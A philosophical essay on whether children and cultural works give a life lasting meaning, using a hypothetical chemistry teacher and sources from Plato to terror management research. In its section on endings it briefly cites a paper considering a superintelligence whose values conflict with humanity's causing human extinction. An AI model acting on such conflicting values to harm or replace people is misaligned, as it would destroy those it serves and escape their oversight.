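# Whether Children and Culture Give Life Its Lasting Meaning, and What Would Follow If Humanity Ended

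## What meaning in life and legacy are, and how a legacy can end

In philosophy, meaning in life is what makes a person's life significant or worthwhile, as distinct from happy or morally good. Many people expect to find much of it in what they leave behind, especially their children and work that outlasts them. Thinkers since Aristotle have written about which purposes would make a life matter, but the subject became a distinct field of English-language analytic philosophy only around the 1980s.

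Suppose a teacher has taught chemistry in the same town for thirty years, raised two children, and published a history of the town's mills. If you asked her late in life what it had all been for, she would probably mention her children first, then some former pupils, and then the book. Now suppose she dies at eighty-five and everyone else dies soon afterwards, including her children, grandchildren, pupils and readers. Her own life went exactly as it would have if they had survived. Did it mean less? Any answer depends on a theory of what meaning is and a view of how much of it comes from legacy.

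### Whose meaning, and what kind of value

The question is about the teacher's life, not the purpose of the human race. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026), Thaddeus Metz distinguishes meaning "in" life, which a person's life can have, from the meaning "of" life in a narrower sense, which only the human species as a whole can have or lack. Most analytic philosophers now study the meaning of individual lives. Either kind of meaning can exist without the other, so the teacher's life might be full of meaning even if humanity exists for no purpose.

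Brooke Alan Trisel (2016), in *Human Extinction, Narrative Ending, and Meaning of Life*, set out two conceptions of how humanity as a whole could be meaningful, given that it will certainly die out. The philosopher Jonathan Knutzen has argued that further cultural developments would make human history more "collectively meaningful", so early extinction would be bad because it would prevent them. Michal Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, replied that if collective meaning works as individual meaning does, it gives us substantially different reasons to prevent extinction than Knutzen had in mind. This debate is about whether humanity's end would be bad, and it leaves open whether that end would take anything away from the teacher.

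Meaning also differs from happiness. Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give a person whatever experiences she liked. A life inside it could be very happy, but few people would offer it as an example of a meaningful life. Meaning differs from moral goodness too, since making a scientific discovery or becoming an excellent dancer seems to add meaning without making anyone more virtuous. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Susan Wolf (2007) describes staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume, so that the wings will stand out at a good angle in the next day's parade. She does not think the lost sleep is good for her or that duty requires it. She acts for what she calls "reasons of love". She finds the same kind of reason at work when she struggles over a philosophy article long past the point where the effort could benefit her, and the teacher redrafting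 her chapter on the 1840s may have similar reasons.

Most philosophers also agree that meaning has final value (it is good for its own sake) and that it comes in degrees. So it makes sense to ask whether someone's life meant less, and an ending could reduce that meaning without removing all of it.

It is less obvious that events after the teacher's death could affect the meaning of her life. Metz treats posthumous meaning as intuitively possible and cites the reception of Van Gogh's paintings. If later admiration can add meaning to a finished life, it seems that a life could also miss out on meaning because nobody is left to admire it. A reader who rejects posthumous meaning will say that the end of humanity can affect the meaning of the teacher's life only through what she expects while she is alive.

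### Subjective, objective and hybrid theories

Subjectivists hold that a person's own attitudes determine what is meaningful for her. The survey chapter *Objectivism, Hybridism, and Subjectivism about Meaning in life* defines the pure version as the view that caring about some part of her life in a suitable way is enough for that part to give her life meaning. Other subjectivists think meaning depends on whether she achieves the goals she ranks highest. On either version, the teacher's life has meaning because her pupils, her children and her book matter to her. The view is attractive because it doesn't require mysterious values out in the world, and because it fits the sense that a meaningful life is one's own. But it counts too many things as meaningful, as in Charles Taylor's example of a person who successfully keeps exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. Some subjectivists accept that such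 a life could be meaningful. Others require a more specific attitude, either a desire central to who the person is or a judgment that she has good reason to value the thing.

Objectivists hold that some things are worth doing regardless of how anyone feels about them. Their usual examples are morality, love, enquiry and creative work. A pure objectivist would say that the teacher's life has meaning because children learned chemistry from her and because the book described the mills accurately, even if the job had bored her for thirty years.

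Wolf's Fitting Fulfillment View is the best-known hybrid theory. Her slogan is that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", and she adds that the person must be able to engage with the valuable thing, for example by creating, protecting or promoting it. She uses the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever, to argue that both attraction and objective value are necessary. Richard Taylor had imagined the gods taking pity on Sisyphus and injecting him with a substance that makes him love stone rolling, which Taylor thought turned a wretched existence into a good one. Wolf disagrees because the work is as futile as before, and Sisyphus is now either deluded about this or too dulled to notice. She then supposes that the stone scares off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community, but that Sisyphus does not care.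 His life now does some good, but it is hard to see that it has become any more meaningful.

This means that the years when the teacher loved her work count fully toward the meaning of her life, but the years when she taught without caring about the work count for little, however much her pupils learned. Metz describes a less strict position, on which objective worth is enough for some meaning and loving the work adds more. That seems to me a more natural way to judge a tired but competent teacher.

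Any theory that makes meaning depend partly on objective value is weakest in its account of that value. Wolf admits that she has no satisfactory account and calls the problem unsolved. She assumes for now that almost anything a significant number of people have valued over a long time is valuable. Daan Evers (2017), in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value*, argues that the odd cases, the hair counters and stone rollers, do not justify requiring objective value. These disputes hardly affect the teacher's case, because teaching, parenthood and local history pass nearly everyone's test for what makes a life meaningful. Her life is meaningful under all the theories, but for different reasons, so they have different implications for what the end of humanity could remove.

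### Legacy, and three claims about it

A person's genetic legacy is her biological descendants and the DNA they inherit from her. Her cultural legacy is what she passes on through works, teaching, discoveries, institutions and example. The teacher has both, and they overlap in her children, who have her DNA and her habits of argument. A former pupil has none of her DNA, but he may explain chemical bonds to his own class in her words, long after he has forgotten where he learned them. If she had adopted her children, her legacy would be entirely cultural.

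People who say that legacy gives life its meaning may be making any of three claims:

- **Legacy adds meaning.** A life that passes something on has more meaning, other things being equal, than one that does not.
- **Legacy is necessary for meaning.** A life that passes nothing on has no meaning, whatever else it contains.
- **Legacy is the whole of meaning.** Nothing gives a life meaning except what it passes on.

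Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction about God and the soul. Some held that life has no meaning without them, and critics usually replied that lives such as Einstein's, Mandela's or Picasso's seem meaningful even if there is no God. Largely for that reason, most defenders now claim only that God or a soul would make a greater meaning possible. In *Does Death Give Meaning to Life?*, Trisel (2015) similarly found too little support for the claim that a life must end to have meaning, but some support for the claim that finitude enhances the meaning of some people's lives.

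The same test works on legacy. Wolf insists that a life devoted to one other person, such as a disabled partner or a frail parent, can be meaningful. A man might spend his best years nursing his mother, have no children, and leave no work behind. When his mother dies, nothing he did goes on, yet it would be strange to call those years meaningless. If those years had meaning, then legacy is not necessary for meaning, and so cannot be the whole of it. Someone who thinks meaning requires a legacy could answer that the man left an example to his neighbours. But if that is enough, almost everyone has a legacy, and the requirement excludes very few lives.

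The butterfly costume raises another problem for the claim that legacy is the whole of meaning. The daughter wore it to a parade and presumably outgrew it. If only legacy counts, the night spent sewing it had meaning only to the extent that it affected the daughter's later life, but a parent would not describe that night this way.

The modest claim still holds, but it leaves open whether legacy adds a little meaning to the teacher's life or supplies most of it. Wolf's theory doesn't require anything to last, and she says that people who grieve that they will make no "big and lasting splash" will "just have to get over it". Yet she also describes a scorned artist who keeps going on the thought that others may one day understand the work, which can happen only if there are others. Samuel Scheffler, who argues that we depend on later generations in general and not only on our own heirs, thinks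 that very little meaning would remain if humanity were soon to die out, while his critics think that a good deal would.

The timing of the end also matters. By the time the teacher dies, her pupils have been using what she taught them for decades. An end soon afterwards cuts her legacy short but does not undo what her pupils have already done with her teaching. This is one reason to be wary of the flat claim that human efforts are pointless if humanity will cease to exist, a claim that Trisel disputes in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*.

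### Losing the feeling and losing the meaning

If the teacher learned from a reliable source that nobody would survive her, she might stop marking homework and abandon the second edition. Her reaction would show that her life had stopped feeling meaningful to her, but not whether it had lost its meaning. People both overestimate and underestimate how meaningful their lives are. Wolf mentions a cult member who finds great purpose in obeying the cult's leader, and Tolstoy, who for a time could see no value in his own novels. She argues that wanting a meaningful life is like wanting company, which people don't get just by believing they have it.

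In two versions of the story, the teacher's feelings don't match the facts. In the first, the news is false. She despairs, but her grandchildren thrive and the town library keeps her book for a century. In the second, the news is true but she never hears it, and she dies content a month before everyone else. An objectivist will consider only what actually happened. A subjectivist who thinks that caring is enough will find nothing missing from the contented teacher's life. A subjectivist who thinks that meaning lies in achieving one's goals may find something missing, if the teacher wrote the book for the town's grandchildren to read.

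On Wolf's theory, loving engagement is half of what makes a life meaningful. So if the false alarm makes the teacher despair and give up work that is still worth doing, her remaining years do have less meaning.

The distinction also limits what thought experiments can establish. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, notes that Scheffler first stated his argument in terms of people's attitudes and later suggested that the actual existence of future people must matter too. Scheffler's reason was that if a drug could make you falsely believe humanity would continue, you would not, before taking it, see it as a way to preserve the value of your life. This is some evidence that people care whether humanity continues, not merely whether they believe it will. Moving from what people care about to what gives their lives meaning requires a further step, which subjectivists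 will find much easier to justify than objectivists will.

### Three endings

How much of the teacher's legacy ends depends on what comes after her. Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition of no longer existing. A violent process would be terrible for those who lived through it, whatever one thinks about legacy, but the teacher's case concerns Being Extinct.

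In an earlier essay for Salon (2023), Torres also distinguished "terminal" extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from "final" extinction, in which it disappears and leaves no successors. Final extinction is the first of the endings. The teacher's family line stops, and although copies of her book may survive for a while, there is nobody to read them and nobody who knows any chemistry.

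Replacement is terminal extinction without final extinction. No humans remain, but they leave artificial successors, AI systems that might take up human projects and values. Her genetic legacy ends as completely as before. Her cultural legacy might not, since the successors could still read her book about the mills and care whether she had the dates right. Danaher's definitions allow for this, because he counts the continued existence of "human-like beings" of any species as a collective afterlife, provided that they share enough of our values and interests. Successors that cared nothing for human things would leave the book unread. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) considers such a case, in which a superintelligence whose values conflict with ours causes our extinction.

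People may disagree about whether replacement is extinction. According to *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the different senses of the word, the definition of humanity often affects whether people should try to prevent its extinction, and by what means, and the choice of definition rests on what they find valuable in human beings. Someone who values the biological species will see replacement as the end of humanity, while someone who values a way of thinking and living might see it as humanity continuing in different bodies.

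In displacement, humans survive, but AI takes over much of what they used to pass on. The teacher's grandchildren learn chemistry from an AI tutor, and when they wonder about the mills, they ask for a history written to their taste and never open hers. Her genetic legacy is intact, but her cultural legacy shrinks. How much meaning her life loses depends on whether legacy is only necessary for meaning or is the whole of it. If some legacy is merely necessary, her children and a few grateful pupils are enough, and she loses nothing. If legacy is the whole of meaning, her life has less of it for each reader her book doesn't reach. The young woman who takes over her classroom may lose more, because the teacher at least had thirty years of pupils who needed her.

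## Children and works as a substitute for personal survival

The oldest explanation of why a legacy matters is that people die and do not want to. On this view, the chemistry teacher cares about her children and her history of the mills because they are the closest she can get to living on. Greek and Chinese writers had proposed versions of this idea by the fourth century BCE, and psychologists began studying it in the laboratory in the twentieth century. The obvious difficulty is that neither her children nor her book is the teacher herself.

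### Diotima's argument

Socrates' speech in Plato's *Symposium* is the fullest ancient statement of the idea that children and works can substitute for personal survival. At a drinking party where the guests take turns praising love, Socrates repeats what he says he learned from Diotima, a wise woman of Mantinea whom Plato may have invented.

Diotima uses "love" broadly, for any desire for good things. She says people love only what they take to be good, and will cut off their own hands and feet if they think them bad. Loving a good thing means wanting to have it, and people want to have it forever. She concludes that love in general is love of "the everlasting possession of the good".

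She then asks what people do about this desire, and answers that they give birth in beauty, either in body or in soul. When Socrates does not follow, she explains that anyone who wants to have the good for ever must also want to exist for ever. A mortal creature can't do that, but it can come as close as possible by reproducing, which leaves a new creature in place of the old one. She thinks this desire for immortality also explains why even weak animals, which can hardly be acting on reasoning, will starve or fight to the death for their young.

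One might object that the new creature is somebody else, but Diotima answers that much the same happens within a single life. We call a man the same person from youth to old age, although his body keeps replacing its hair, flesh, bones and blood, and his habits, opinions and fears come and go. He even loses his knowledge, and when he recollects something, new knowledge replaces the old and seems to be the same. Mortal things last "by substitution", unlike the divine, which lasts by staying the same. If a man survives from one year to the next in this way, having a child is a larger step of the same kind.

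Diotima's other example is fame. Alcestis died in place of her husband Admetus, and Achilles died avenging his friend Patroclus. She claims that neither would have done it without expecting to be remembered, and that people run greater risks for a lasting name than for their children.

Diotima ranks works above children. She says that people who are pregnant only in body have children and hope that the children will preserve their memory. People who are pregnant in soul bring forth wisdom and virtue, in the form of poems, inventions and, best of all, laws. Such a man looks for a noble young person to educate, and they rear the resulting ideas together, with a closer bond than ordinary parents have. Diotima calls these offspring "fairer and more immortal". They are fairer because they consist of wisdom and virtue, which a human child may not acquire, and more immortal because Homer's poems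 and Solon's laws have kept those men's names alive. She adds that Greeks and foreigners have built temples to honour people for such works, but never for their human children.

Whether works outlast descendants is a factual question, and Diotima answers it by citing a few very famous people. Near its start, her argument also relies on an ambiguity in the word "always". A woman may want, at every moment of her life, to have good things. That gives her a reason to look after her health and savings, but not to want immortality. Diotima needs her to want to have good things for all time, which is a much stranger desire, and Socrates grants this without objection.

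By the time Diotima reaches Homer, her argument has also moved away from lasting by substitution. The *Iliad* preserves Homer's name and something he thought worth making, which may be what he wanted, but it isn't a newer version of him in the way that a man of fifty is a newer version of the man he was at twenty. Plato didn't mean lasting through children or works to be the highest human aim. Diotima calls everything up to this point the "lesser mysteries" of love, then describes the contemplation of beauty itself, which neither grows nor decays.

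### Not perishing, in China

The *Zuozhuan*, a chronicle from about the fourth century BCE, contains a conversation on the same subject. Fan Xuanzi, a minister of the state of Jin, asks a visitor named Mu Shu what people mean by "dying without perishing". He suggests his own family as an example, which traces its line back through several dynasties to a legendary emperor. As 5000yan's *死而不朽 (Deathless Legacy)* retells the passage, Mu Shu considers it ordinary to keep up a family name, a temple and the ancestral sacrifices. He says the best way of not perishing is to establish virtue, followed by deeds and then words. His example is a dead minister of his own state whose sayings people still repeated.

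Mu Shu agrees with Diotima that a family line is the lesser achievement, but he does not claim that the minister still exists in any sense. Verso Books' *On Immortality* explains that this kind of immortality is a reputation that does not decay, so it depends on human judgement. The essay quotes the sinologist Simon Leys, who thought the ancient Chinese believed that people could survive only in other people, through memory and the written word, and not through monuments.

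Mencius, the Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, gave descendants far more importance. He said that of the three ways to fail one's parents, the worst is to have no heir. He used this to defend the legendary emperor Shun, who married without telling his parents because he feared he would otherwise be left childless. The later commentator Zhao Qi explained that a man without an heir ends the sacrifices to his ancestors. On this account, having a son is primarily a duty to the dead and only secondarily a way for a man to live on. Mencius might therefore have faulted even a man who spent his best years nursing his mother but had no children. The arrangement is also fragile, because a single childless descendant can end the sacrifices for everyone before him.

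Hu Shi (1891–1962), a leading Chinese liberal, thought the three ways of not perishing left out nearly everyone. Elvin (1978), in *Self-Liberation and Self-Immolation in Modern Chinese Thought*, quotes his account of how his mother's death changed his mind. Hu reflected that her activities had never gone beyond the details of the home, yet he could see her influence in the faces of the people who came to mourn her. He concluded that everything anyone does is immortal. In a 1919 essay, he explained this by distinguishing the "lesser self", the individual, from the "greater self", society through all its generations. The lesser self dies, but its every word and deed, good or evil, becomes part of the greater self and helps form later people. In *A View of Immortality* (2013), a talk published long after his death, Hu called this "social immortality" and described it as "essentially a Chinese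 view".

Under Hu's theory, a teacher survives as surely in a pupil who unknowingly borrows her explanation of chemical bonds as in a reader of her book. Hannah Arendt would not have gone so far. In the passage that Verso Books places beside Hu's, she writes that the common world outlasts the generations only to the extent that it appears in public.

If every act is immortal, so are careless remarks and badly taught lessons, and immortality can't distinguish a meaningful life from a wasted one. Hu seems to have seen this, because he turned quickly from the fact of influence to the duty it gave him never to forget the social effect of any word he spoke. What a person leaves then matters more than the fact that she leaves something. Hu's contemporary Zhang Dongsun agreed that people live on only in the consequences of their actions but, as Elvin reports, denied that people who add nothing to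 human progress deserve to be called imperishable, however famous they are.

The idea also carries a political danger. Elvin finds that Chinese thinkers of this period often set out to free the individual but ended up dissolving the individual into some larger whole. Hu denied doing this, arguing that the future of the greater self depends on what each lesser self does. But during the Cultural Revolution, young people learned to think of themselves as screws in the machine of communism. The writer Dai Qing later recalled wishing that each of them could give up a year of life to add a minute to Mao's.

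### Lifton and Becker

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, saw the Cultural Revolution as an attempt by an ageing leader and his followers to make the revolution outlive them. He used the term "symbolic immortality" for the sense of living on through something else without surviving death oneself, and he distinguished five modes of it. The biological mode runs through children and can widen to a nation or a species. The creative mode runs through works, teaching and smaller influences of the kind Hu had in mind. The theological mode relies on a spiritual conquest of death, and the natural mode on the thought that the earth will still be there. The fifth mode, experiential transcendence, needs no legacy, because it consists of becoming so absorbed in an experience that time and death seem to drop away. Lifton worried that nuclear weapons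 had weakened the other four, since people who can picture a world without descendants or readers have more trouble feeling that they will live on through them.

In *The Beginning and the End* (2014), the philosopher Clément Vidal also lists five kinds of immortality, but his are spiritual, individual, creative, evolutionary and cosmological. By individual immortality he means not dying, for instance through medicine that stops ageing. Listing it with poems and offspring makes it easy to forget that, of these three, only individual immortality keeps the person alive.

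In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that people could not function if they felt the full terror of knowing they will die. He thought each culture therefore offers its members a "hero system", a set of roles in which they can earn a feeling of lasting importance, whether by raising a family, founding a business or dying for their country. On this account, culture is a defence against the fear of death, and the teacher's pride in her book is partly a way of not thinking about her own. Lifton, by contrast, thought that people could accept that they would die and still reasonably want to be connected with what came before them and what would come after. Even if Becker was right about the teacher's motives, her book would be just as accurate, and the town would have just as much reason to want it.

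### Do reminders of death make people want children?

In the 1980s the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's idea into terror management theory, which they could test. In a typical experiment, they asked one group to write briefly about their own death and another about something else unpleasant, such as dental pain. After a distracting task, both groups answered questions about their values or wishes. If culture and family protect people from the fear of death, the first group should be more attached to them than the second group.

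Wisman and Goldenberg (2005), in *From the Grave to the Cradle*, applied this method to the number of children people wanted. In three studies, they compared people who had been reminded of death with control groups. Men wanted more children after the reminder, but women did not. The researchers had reason to expect a difference, because a career can also give a person a feeling of lasting worth, and women might see children as a threat to their careers. In the third study, women's responses to the reminder depended on how strongly they were striving for a career, but men's did not. In a fourth study, the researchers drew women's attention to the possibility of combining children with a career, and these women did want more children after thinking about death.

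Immo Fritsche and colleagues (2007) also found that reminders of death strengthened the wish for children, according to Peraza and Soenke. Children can continue their parents' beliefs as well as their genes, and Peraza and Soenke ask what happens when children turn out to be nothing like their parents, a question the earlier experiments left open. *Self‐transcendence as a psychological parenthood motive* describes related experiments. In the first, thinking about death strengthened people's wish to have children to reach beyond themselves, but left their other motives for parenthood unchanged. In two more, it made some participants more willing to adopt, in one case a fourteen-year-old. A child that age has already had most of her upbringing and has none of an adoptive parent's DNA, so those participants can't have been responding to a wish to pass on their genes.

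A rival explanation comes from the biology of life histories and doesn't involve immortality. Organisms divide limited resources between reproducing and everything else, and where death is likely to come early, reproducing soon can be an advantage. Griskevicius, Delton and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental Contingency in Life History Strategies*, tested how cues of mortality affect when people want children, as opposed to how many. After such cues, people who had grown up relatively poor wanted children sooner, while those who had grown up relatively wealthy preferred to wait. If reminders of death simply made people want a substitute for survival, it is hard to see why those from wealthier backgrounds would want to delay having children.

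A more serious doubt concerns the method itself. A 2010 review by Brian Burke and colleagues covered 277 experiments on reminders of death and found a sizeable average effect, but such averages come out too high when journals mostly publish successes. In Many Labs 4, published by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2022, seventeen laboratories repeated a classic 1994 experiment in which American students who had thought about death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. The effect did not appear in the new data from 1,550 people, whether or not their laboratory followed a procedure that the original researchers had helped to design. Pyszczynski and two colleagues had objected to an earlier version of the analysis. They said that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required, and that when those laboratories were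 left out, the effect returned at the sites with expert advice. The published version still found no effect.

Many Labs 4 included no questions about children, so it did not refute Wisman and Goldenberg. But it removed much of the prior reason to trust their findings, because their experiments used the same kind of reminder and relied on the same theory. They also found the effect in men, but in women only under further conditions, and chance can produce such a pattern when researchers compare subgroups. Until someone repeats the work on children with samples similar in size to those in Many Labs 4, it is better to treat the result as tentative.

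Becker's view loses some experimental support here, though he based it on anthropology and psychoanalysis rather than questionnaires. Diotima's argument is barely affected, because she claimed that a mortal who wants the good forever has reason to leave something behind, and nobody can test that by seeing whether writing about death for a few minutes changes people's answers about family size.

### Whether the substitute works

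If the teacher really wants not to die, her daughter and her book can't give her that. Her daughter will have many experiences after the funeral, but the teacher will have none of them, and a book has no experiences at all. Woody Allen joked that he would rather achieve immortality by not dying than through his work, and most people who are frightened of death would see his point.

Even if the teacher has been losing and replacing herself all her life, as Diotima would say, at sixty she remembers being thirty, and at thirty she could look forward to being sixty, or dread it. She can't look forward to her daughter's old age in that way, and her daughter doesn't remember the teacher's childhood. The daughter doesn't take her place either. The two are alive together for fifty years, which would be odd if one were the continuation of the other.

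In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit defended a view related to Diotima's but more careful. He argued that a person's survival consists only of physical and psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, and that the psychological ones come in degrees. After he came to believe this, his own death seemed less bad to him. Nobody alive afterwards would be him, but some people would remember him, and some would act on his advice. On this view, surviving and leaving a legacy are less different. This comforts mainly those who, like Parfit, have already stopped thinking that being the same person is what matters.

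One could also reply that a substitute doesn't have to do everything the original did, just as saccharin sweetens tea without being sugar. That is fair, and whether a legacy can be a substitute then depends on what the teacher wanted more life for. If she wanted more mornings and more conversations, her legacy gives her neither. If she wanted to see the second edition through the press and keep the school's laboratory open, other people can do those things after she dies, but then survival was never her aim. Bernard Williams made a similar point in his 1973 essay on the Makropulos case, about a woman who has lived for three centuries and is bored with life. Some desires, which he called categorical, don't depend on the assumption that one will be alive, and these give a person a reason to go on living. The teacher wants to live long enough to correct her book because she wants it to be right,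 but a good former pupil with her notes could correct it instead.

The best reply to the charge that the substitute fails is that people want the things they value to continue, and have wrongly described this as wanting to continue themselves. Samuel Scheffler holds a view of this kind about the preservation of values. This reply explains Diotima's own examples better than she does. Dying young for a reputation would be a terrible choice for a woman who wanted above all not to die, but if Alcestis wanted Admetus to live, she got exactly what she died for. The reply also fits Hu's mother, who presumably brought up her son for his sake, without thinking of leaving a mark on the greater self.

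Still, the reply doesn't account for everything. If the teacher had to choose between a flourishing school that has forgotten her and a closed one with her statue outside, she would very likely choose the first. But she would be unhappy to learn that a rival had published an identical history of the mills a month before hers, even though the town would be just as well informed. Diotima was right that people care about their names, and Fan Xuanzi was proud of his own ancestors, not of ancestors in general. People want good things to continue, and they also want to have had some part in them. The second wish is not a wish to survive, and death doesn't frustrate it, because the teacher will always have written the book.

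## Whether reproduction is the purpose of a human life

Some people who don't want to live on through their children still think that the purpose of human life is to have children. Their reason comes from evolutionary biology, and it would apply to the chemistry teacher even if she had never thought about her own death. In 2005 a man signing as David D. sent a version of it to AskPhilosophers, a website where academic philosophers answer questions from the public. He was not religious and accepted evolution, and he had concluded that the meaning of life, for plants and people alike, is to pass on their genes.

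If he was right, the teacher fulfilled her purpose by having her two children, and her thirty years of teaching mattered mainly because they paid for the children's food. A childless colleague who taught just as well would have failed to fulfill the purpose of their life.

### The evolutionary argument

People rarely set this argument out in full, but it seems to need three premises:

- Natural selection shaped human beings to pass on their genes.
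- If a process shaped a thing to do something, then doing it is the thing's purpose.
- A human life gets its meaning from fulfilling the purpose of human beings.

Together they imply that a human life gets its meaning from passing on genes.

Biologists would accept the statement about natural selection, but only as shorthand. Selection happens when organisms differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Over many generations, those variants become common. The process has no goal, and a variant that helps its bearers now can spread even if it will ruin the species later. Selection shaped humans to reproduce, but that does not make reproduction their purpose, just as a river that rounds pebbles does not make roundness the purpose of a pebble.

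Scientific American's *Is the Meaning of Your Life to Make Babies?*, a post from the magazine's former blog network, concedes that evolution has no direction and that genes are not conscious. It adds that we cannot simply dismiss evolution, because it explains who we are and how we got here. That is true, but how someone came to exist does not determine what he should do. For example, a man whose parents met because they missed the same train would not exist if they had caught it, but that fact gives him no obligations.

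Natural selection gave people sexual desire, a taste for sugar and a fondness for babies, because ancestors with these tendencies tended to have more surviving descendants. It did not give people the aim of spreading their genes. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, many more would donate sperm. Couples who use contraception satisfy a desire that selection produced while preventing its usual result.

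Selection can still create purposes of a kind. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but biologists say its function is to pump. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. We have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they thumped. On this account, an organ can have a function that nobody intended. A defender of the evolutionary argument could say that reproduction is the function of a whole human being, as pumping is of a heart. I doubt the comparison holds, because a heart has its function within a body and a person isn't an organ of anything larger.

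An evolved function gives biologists a standard for judging when something works badly, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to act. The teacher has a reason to keep her heart pumping because she wants to live and has things to do, and how hearts evolved doesn't strengthen that reason. When a function conflicts with a person's interests, it seems to give them no reason at all. Storing fat helped people survive famines, but a man with diabetes has no reason to keep storing it. Jealous rage may have evolved because it helped some men leave more descendants, but no one would tell a jealous husband that giving way to it adds meaning to his life.

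Even if someone intended a purpose for a life, that purpose wouldn't determine whether the life had meaning. Suppose a couple have a son because they need someone to take over the farm. Unlike natural selection, they had an aim, and he knows what it was. He can still ask whether he should be a farmer, and if he becomes a good nurse instead, that doesn't make his life meaningless. Richard Heck (2005), the philosopher who answered David D., made a similar point. People who ask about the meaning of life usually want to know how they ought to live, and Heck doubted that they could learn much about that from the theory of evolution.

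Richard Dawkins, who popularised the gene's point of view in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), did not think that people have to serve their genes. The book treats bodies as machines that genes build to preserve themselves, but it also says that we alone on earth can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators", and Dawkins later gave contraception as an everyday example. This is consistent with the rest of the book. Genes act too slowly to control behaviour from moment to moment, so they influence it only indirectly, much as a programmer influences a chess computer's games without choosing the moves. The brains that genes help to build can learn, plan ahead and take up aims that do nothing for the genes. "Rebel" is a metaphor, since a woman who decides not to have children isn't disobeying anyone.

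The argument also ranks lives oddly. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a man believed to have fathered more than 550 children to stop donating sperm to new prospective parents. Judged by genes passed on, his life would be among the most meaningful in Europe. The Scientific American post asks whether we honour the most popular sperm donor as humanity's greatest philanthropist, and it lists Jane Austen, Florence Nightingale and Vincent van Gogh among people who, as far as we know, had no biological children. Counting the genes a person shares with relatives might help, since a childless aunt who helps raise her nephews would then get some credit. But the adoptive mother of an unrelated child would still get none, and neither would a teacher for anything she does for her pupils.

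### Taylor's glow-worms

Even without any appeal to genes, the claim that each life is for producing the next has a problem, which Richard Taylor's essay *The Meaning of Life* illustrates with the glow-worms of New Zealand. Their glowing tails make cave ceilings look full of stars. Each worm hangs in the dark for months, luring insects into a sticky thread and eating them. It then becomes a winged adult that cannot feed and lives for a day or two, mates and lays eggs. The worms often catch and eat the adults too. This cycle has gone on for millions of years and produces only more glow-worms.

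Taylor finds the same pattern in cicadas, which spend seventeen years underground for one brief flight, and in human lives. Most human effort, he says, goes into homes and families, and so into raising people who will do the same. Sisyphus has to go back down the hill for his stone himself, whereas "we leave this to our children".

The view that reproduction is the purpose of life leads to a regress. Suppose the whole point of the teacher's life is to produce her daughter, the whole point of her daughter's life is to produce a grandson, and so on. If the family eventually ends with someone who has no children, his life has no point, and neither do the lives whose only point was to lead to his. If the family never ends, the point of each life always lies in the next, and we never reach a life that is worth living for anything it contains. Since the problem arises either way, it does not come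 from the prospect of extinction.

Money works differently, because people exchange it for things like bread, shoes and train tickets. A shopkeeper takes a banknote only because she expects someone else to take it from her, but if nobody ever got anything for a banknote except another banknote, there would be no reason to accept one.

A parent can answer that she did not have a daughter just to get grandchildren. She expected her daughter's life to be good in itself, with friends, interesting work and arguments at dinner. This answer stops the regress, but a parent who gives it can no longer claim that reproduction is the purpose of life, because the teacher's life can contain all these goods with or without children. The parent can still make the modest claim about legacy, that giving someone a good life was worthwhile and added meaning to her own, because the regress is not an objection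 to that claim.

Taylor concluded instead that what matters is having a task and the will to do it. He imagined Sisyphus using his stones to build a beautiful temple that would last for ever, and then having nothing to do for eternity but look at it, which Taylor thought would be hell. Seen from within, he thought, even a glow-worm's life is exactly what the worm has the will to pursue. Wolf's objection to the contented Sisyphus applies here too, but even if Taylor was right, reproduction has no special standing. A woman whose will is in her chemistry lessons has as much meaning in her life as a woman whose will is in her family. In a later piece for Philosophy Now, *The Meaning of Life (III)*, Taylor held that only creative lives are meaningful, which presumably excludes the glow-worm's.

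### The value of raising a child

Most parents would say their children give their lives meaning, and they may be right even if the evolutionary argument is wrong. In *Family Values* (2014), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift locate the value in the relationship between parents and the children they raise. A young child depends on her parents completely, did not choose them and cannot leave. They must use their authority over her for her good, which includes helping her become independent. She loves them without the tact and reserve that adults have with their friends, and they will probably know her more closely than they ever know anyone else. Brighouse and Swift argue that no friendship, marriage or job offers this combination, and that many adults, though not all, would flourish less without it.

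Their subject is flourishing rather than meaning, but the relationship fits Wolf's theory because it consists of loving engagement with someone who deserves it. The butterfly costume is a small example. The relationship also avoids Taylor's regress because its value doesn't depend on grandchildren. If a couple's son dies when he is nine, their family line may end with him, but on this account the nine years they spent raising him were as meaningful as any other parents' nine years.

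An adoptive mother has everything that Brighouse and Swift describe, while the sperm donor has none of it, however many children he has fathered, unless he is raising some of them. Both results seem right to me, and the evolutionary argument implies the reverse.

The childless teacher's case is less clear. She cares about her pupils and uses her authority for their good, but she has thirty of them at a time, they go home at four o'clock, and after a year or two they move on. If she badly wanted children, Brighouse and Swift would say that she has missed something important and that her pupils don't make up for it. If she never wanted any, she may be one of the adults who can flourish without them. Either way, her life may have as much meaning overall as her colleague's, because raising children takes time that she may have spent on something equally worthwhile.

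This account does not explain why people so often want biological children and go through years of fertility treatment before they consider adoption. Some may want to be pregnant, or find adoption slow and uncertain. Others think the biological tie is valuable in itself.

### Knowing one's relatives

The philosopher David Velleman gave the best-known defence of that view in *Family History* (2005). He begins with his great-grandmother Golda, who signed her children's birth certificates in London with an x. Three generations later, he and both his brothers were university professors. Velleman knows he inherited her family's striving as well as its benefits, but he can't tell how much of the striving came from his upbringing and how much from his genes.

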